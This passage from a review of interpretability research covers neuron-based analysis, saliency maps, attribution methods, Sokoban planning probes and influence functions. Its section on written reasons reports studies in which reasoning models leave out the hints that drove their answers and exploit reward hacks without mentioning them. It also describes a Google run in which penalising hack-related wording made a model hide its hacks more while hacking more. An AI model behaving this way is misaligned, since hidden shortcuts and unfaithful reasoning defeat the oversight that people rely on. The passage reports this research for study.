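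If networks work this way, naming single neurons is largely a waste of time. Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of "features". There are many more features than neurons, but only a few are active at a time, and researchers hope that each has one meaning. Anthropic first used sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model and later scaled them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Rudin's criticism of approximate explanations would apply here too, because researchers are studying an approximation of the model instead of the model itself.

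### The 2026 case for neurons

Cammarata argues in his essay that this move was based on a mistake. He helped find the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons and recovered by later neurons. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published example. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports him as saying that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

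Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Smaller networks used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things in one neuron.

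Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In his view, much of what looked like a mixture of jobs grew from a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

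A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested some of this on another Qwen model. An AI agent wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used each description in three ways. It judged with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier. It simulated strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. It also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. These are harder tests than asking whether a label sounds right, and the simulation test measures the neuron's effect on the model.

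Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each token, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same error falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, a person can't read an explanation with hundreds of thousands of parts.

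In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In one Llama model, a single neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

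They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. This fits the evidence from model editing, since a ROME update changes how a layer responds to a whole pattern of activations rather than relying on one "Space Needle" neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

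Other researchers remain unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. Hilton's objection holds even if Cammarata is right, because being able to read part of a model doesn't mean understanding the whole system.

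The return to neurons revives the idea behind network dissection that a network's own units are a sensible place to start, and Tigges and colleagues cite the 2017 paper among the early evidence for it. But the main advocate of this return came from the OpenAI tradition and was revising that tradition's own examples. Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to break whole models into understandable parts. Its new priorities, listed in Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions.

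## Heat maps, written reasons, agent explanations and example-based methods after 2021

The MIT group's work on single neurons led fairly directly to methods for editing language models. Researchers still use some of the program's other methods, such as drawing heat maps over images and splitting an agent's reward into types, but they mostly study language models with techniques developed outside the program.

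### Heat maps in medicine and object detection

Grad-CAM remains common in research on medical images, where it suits the convolutional classifiers trained on X-rays and scans. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps from Grad-CAM and six other methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM's shortfall was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, probably in part because of its coarse grid.

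This test measures agreement with people, so it has the weakness that Petsiuk and colleagues saw in the pointing game. A low score may come from a bad classifier or a bad map, though in either case the map fails to show a doctor where the abnormality is.

It is harder to tell how often people use Grad-CAM outside research. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* says that its author had never seen anybody use Grad-CAM in industry, though the author admits this is a feeling, not an argument.

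RISE has a clearer line of descent. Two of its three authors helped to extend it to object detectors in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2021). Their method, D-RISE, scores how well each detection *j* in a masked image matches the original detection *t*:

*s*(*t*, *j*) = IoU(*boxₜ*, *boxⱼ*) × cos(*pₜ*, *pⱼ*) × *oⱼ*

The first factor is the overlap of the two boxes. The second is the similarity of their lists of class probabilities, and *oⱼ* is the detector's confidence that the new box contains an object. The highest *s* becomes the score for that mask, and RISE then averages the masks, weighted by their scores, to produce the heat map.

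Suppose a mask hides a pedestrian's legs. The new box overlaps the old one by 0.5, the class probabilities hardly change (0.98) and the confidence is 0.6, so the score is about 0.29. If the mask hides only her bag, the factors might be 0.95, 1 and 0.9, for a score of about 0.86, so the legs matter more. Because the formula multiplies the factors, the map does not show whether hiding the legs mainly affected the position of the box, the class or the confidence.

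Kitware's toolkit includes D-RISE, and Microsoft has released its own implementation. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) reviews D-RISE as one of the notable methods for explaining object detectors. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad searched Google Scholar for "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection" and found 1,070 articles from 2022 and 3,680 from 2024. These counts include any article that contains both phrases, so they exaggerate the size of the field. The paper describes research on explaining detectors as scarce compared with research on classifiers.

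### A limit on attribution methods

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) formalized older doubts about heat maps in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some of the questions people want them to answer. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

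Two models with a single input, *x*, show why. Suppose the baseline is *x* = 0 and the actual input is *x* = 1. The first model returns *x*. The second rises from 0 to 2 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 1 at *x* = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so a complete method must give *x* a score of 1 in both models. Yet a slight increase in *x* would raise the first model's output, while a slight decrease would raise the second's. A user who sees only the score cannot tell which way to change the input to raise the output.

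The theorems also apply to finding features a model should not rely on, and to advising people what to change to get a different decision. They do not directly cover RISE and Grad-CAM, the two best-known heat maps in the program's history. RISE is linear but not complete. In the earlier example, revealing both regions A and B raised the score by 0.8. The Shapley values, 0.7 and 0.1, add up to that amount, but the RISE values, 0.85 and 0.55, add up to 1.4. Grad-CAM is neither linear nor complete, because it discards negative values.

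This is not a reason to prefer RISE or Grad-CAM, since each also reduces a complicated function to one number per region. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs that test it. Atrey and colleagues had done much the same when they moved the bricks in Breakout to see whether the bright spot followed the tunnel.

### Attribution for language models

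Researchers also score how much each part of a text contributed to a language model's answer. *ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, does this for answers based on a set of documents. It deletes random groups of sentences, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a linear model in which most sentences have a weight of zero. The sentences with the largest weights are the ones the answer depended on, and a few dozen deletions are enough to find them.

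The random deletions resemble RISE's masks, but the linear fit comes from LIME, which is older than the XAI program. Integrated gradients, which researchers also use on language models, came from Google. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model affect one another, come from circuit research. Some heat map methods for images therefore descend directly from the program, while attribution methods for language models mostly resemble the program's work but have other sources.

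### Written reasons and hidden causes

Later researchers reused the Berkeley team's datasets. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) used VQA-X and ACT-X in *NLX-GPT*, where a single language model writes the answer and the reason in one sentence. In *DriveGPT4* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the driving videos and explanations in BDD-X to train a language model that answers questions about a drive and predicts the car's speed and steering. These datasets record onlookers' reasons rather than a network's, so the later work has the same limitation as the Berkeley team's.

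Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and each new word depends on the text so far. The working can therefore influence the answer, as the written observations in Berkeley's 2020 driving system could influence the car's path. But a model can also use information that it never writes down, so writing out the working may not fully avoid the problem.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test for such omissions. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint at one of the answers. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Kim and colleagues did not run such a test on their driving controller.

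The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to take the reward in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The test shows that written reasoning can leave out a decisive cause of the model's answer. It is weaker evidence about hard problems, where a model may need its written steps to reach the answer.

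Google has since published results from a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was separate from any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
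|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often, although the comparison uses only one run of each kind. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

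Training rewarded Berkeley's text generators for sentences that people would have written, and it penalised Google's model for text that disclosed its shortcuts. Neither kind of training checked whether the text matched what the network had done.

The hint test resembles the work in the Berkeley papers, but that does not show that it came from them. It uses none of their datasets or metrics, and language researchers were already arguing about faithful explanations in the 2019 dispute over attention. Anca Dragan was a professor at Berkeley during the program, but she did not co-write its papers on written reasons, so her role at Google does not establish a link either.

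### What researchers kept from the agent work

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers papers up to 2024, shows roughly which of the Oregon State team's methods other researchers took up.

| Method | Later use in the survey |
|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | 8 of the 10 works that explain an action by its expected reward, 3 of them by the Oregon State team |
| Blur maps for Atari agents | 3 later works build on them |
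| Turning a recurrent policy into a Moore machine | 2 works, with shared authors |

Reward decomposition spread furthest. Iucci and colleagues applied it to a robot working beside a person, using the difference bars to compare two robot speeds on four types of reward. Rietz and colleagues combined the bars with a hierarchical policy, in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level ones, so that a user can see which subtask the agent is pursuing and why it prefers an action. Tsuchiya and colleagues divided an action's value by situation instead of by reward. They trained extra networks to estimate how much of the value comes from each user-defined type of situation the action might lead to.

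State machines were little used outside the laboratory that developed them. Researchers who want a readable copy of a policy most often choose a decision tree, which accounts for 17 of the 34 such copies in the survey. Heat maps are still popular, with 32 works, but 15 of these use attention inside the agent's network and only 10 alter the image. Four apply Grad-CAM to agents. Only five works explain an action by showing a changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently, and one of them is by CAMEL's researchers.

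These numbers show what researchers tried, which is a poor guide to what works. Only 55 of the 238 papers compare their method with another way of explaining agents. The survey refers readers to one of these, by Atrey and colleagues, for a detailed analysis of saliency maps.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Recent studies of game-playing networks look for plans inside the agent. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019 researchers at DeepMind built a Sokoban agent called DRC, which learned by trial and error without an explicit model of the game's rules. DRC solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move. That looks like planning, but an agent that reacts without planning might also improve if its network needs the extra time to process the level.

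Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. A probe is a very simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. For each square of the board, the agent's memory holds 32 numbers in each layer, written as a vector *g*. The probe calculates a score *wₖ* · *g* for each of five classes: the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will ever leave it. A second kind of probe predicts how the agent itself will arrive at the square.

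A probe has only 160 weights (five vectors of 32 numbers), too few to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes that received the board instead of the agent's memory did much worse. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the moves that the probes read from its memory became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was improving a plan.

A probe can find information that the network stores but never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to the agent's memory along the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

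| Layer altered | Agent takes the long route | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between sets, so the evidence for boxes in layer 1 is fairly weak. In layer 3, the evidence is strong for both the agent and boxes. The researchers based their account of how the agent plans, by searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, on examples they inspected.

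Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained more of this search in another DRC network. They did not need probes, because single channels of the memory already held the plan. A high value in a "box right" channel at a square means that a box there will go right. Of the 96 channels, 59 represented paths. The researchers erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the current board, which disturbs the network less than setting them to zero throughout. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels.

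Some of the weights between these channels extend a path by copying a "right" value to the next square in that direction. Weaker weights start a turn, so the network turns mainly when it cannot continue straight. At a wall, negative values stop the path and spread back along it, erasing the last few moves so that another route can replace them. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. The agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, could then solve a 40 × 40 level.

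Bush and colleagues cite the Atari heat maps of Greydanus and colleagues as an example of a different approach. Citing Atrey and colleagues, they decided against heat maps because interpreting them can be subjective. The XAI teams' work thus influenced the study partly as an example of what to avoid. The study's methods came from elsewhere, including 2016 research on linear probes and Google's work on concepts in networks. Taufeeque and colleagues took inspiration from circuit research on image models.

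Koul and colleagues did not explain the ten symbols of their Pong machine. Taufeeque and colleagues, however, could label most of the 96 channels, but 21 remained hard to interpret.

### Tracing a language model's training data

Influence functions became the main starting point for tracing a language model's output to its training data. The obstacle is the size of *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, which has a row and a column for every weight. A single layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, so its part of *H* would have 10¹⁶ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic approximated each layer's part of *H* by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For the layer above, these have about 200 million entries in total.

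The researchers applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the most influential passages tended to share an idea with the output, while in small ones they often shared only words. But influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of the key phrases. For example, a passage that names a person and then their office had little influence on a sentence that names the office first.

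Chih-Kuan Yeh, who had led the work on representer points at Carnegie Mellon, also moved on to language models. He published *First Is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) with colleagues including Pradeep Ravikumar, who had also worked on representer points. The paper is partly a criticism of methods that, like representer points, use only a network's last layer. The features in that layer are so widely shared that many training examples get large scores of opposite sign. If one example contributes +50 and others together contribute −49, the net effect is only 1. Deleting the example with the highest score may also change little, because retraining adjusts the rest.

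Yeh and colleagues instead used the first layer, which turns words into vectors. They adapted TracIn, a method from Google that adds up, over saved stages of training, how similar an example's gradient is to that of the output:

Σₛ ηₛ ∇*Lᵢ* · ∇*Lₜ*

Here ηₛ is the size of the training steps at stage *s*. Deleting the examples this method chose changed the model's behaviour more than deleting those chosen using the last layer. The researchers and the problem therefore came directly from the program, but a method with a different origin replaced representer points.

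Google researchers applied the gradient approach to a full training collection in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). They searched more than 160 billion tokens for passages that influenced the answers of a model with 8 billion weights. To check a passage, they trained the model on it for one more step and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. The passages their method found had a larger effect than those from a keyword search, but the keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact.

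A passage can raise the probability of "Paris" without mentioning the question, for example by making Paris a more familiar answer to questions about cities. The passages that influence an answer are often different from those that support it, which matters to anyone who hopes to cite influential passages as sources. This gap narrowed as models grew.

### Exact models and scene grammars

Researchers later used tractable probabilistic models to control language models. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) came from Guy Van den Broeck's group at UCLA, which had acknowledged the XAI program in earlier papers on tractable models. A language model picks one word at a time, so it cannot easily guarantee that a sentence will contain a required word such as "dog". The researchers trained a simpler model, a hidden Markov model, to imitate the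 language model. For each possible next word, the simpler model can calculate exactly how likely the finished sentence is to meet the requirement. The system multiplies that probability by the language model's probability for the word.

Suppose the language model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4. The simpler model puts the chance of a later "dog" at 0.2 after "the" and 0.6 after "a". Multiplying these gives 0.12 for "the" and 0.24 for "a", so the system prefers "a". As in the cooking system, the calculation is exact only for the simpler model. The purpose has also changed from explaining an output to controlling it.

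Few researchers outside the circle of Song-Chun Zhu, who led the UCLA team, still seem to use and-or graphs. The reinforcement learning survey mentions the bottle-opening robot, but only in a section on planning, a neighbouring field. Large networks now learn to recognise scenes without a hand-designed grammar.

### The dispute over interpretability's record

In 2025 people argued publicly about whether any of this research had paid off. Google DeepMind researchers announced in March that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. A month later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for the magazine AI Frontiers, that the returns so far had been "roughly nonexistent".

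Their theoretical argument is that a short explanation of a large model must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would be larger than it needed to be. Rudin had made a similar objection to approximate explanations.

They also list disappointments. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one pattern until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. Researchers studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, took months to find the parts involved in one task, and their explanation fit less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

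Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism of saliency maps is too broad. They rely on the fact that guided backpropagation failed the test with randomised layers, but plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed it. The compression argument is also stronger against explaining a whole model than against answering one question about it. For example, a heat map could show that an Atari agent relied on hint pixels without describing the rest of its policy, though it would give no assurance about cases that nobody thought to test.

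Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change behaviour. Bush and colleagues used a similar method when they added a probe's vectors to the Sokoban agent's memory, so the two sides share some tools.

Amodei argues, in part, that interpretability would be valuable because the law requires explanations for some decisions and because scientists would learn more from AI predictions about DNA and proteins if they understood the patterns behind them. The critics can accept this and still doubt that a detailed explanation is achievable.

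*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, addresses that doubt more directly, though it is not a reply to the article. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that it therefore makes sense to ask how well an explanation fits a model. They define a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the model itself, refers to things that really exist inside it, gives the causal steps and can be refuted. Most of the XAI program's explanations would not qualify, because a heat map leaves out the causal steps and a sentence modelled on human reasons may not refer to anything in the network.

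Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the approach can succeed only if a conjecture holds, roughly that people can understand the explanations networks contain. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject that assumption for large models. The Sokoban network is one case that supports it. Researchers read the network's plan, worked out much of how the network builds it, and used that knowledge to make the agent solve larger boards. But the network has only 96 channels of memory and plays a game whose rules people already know.
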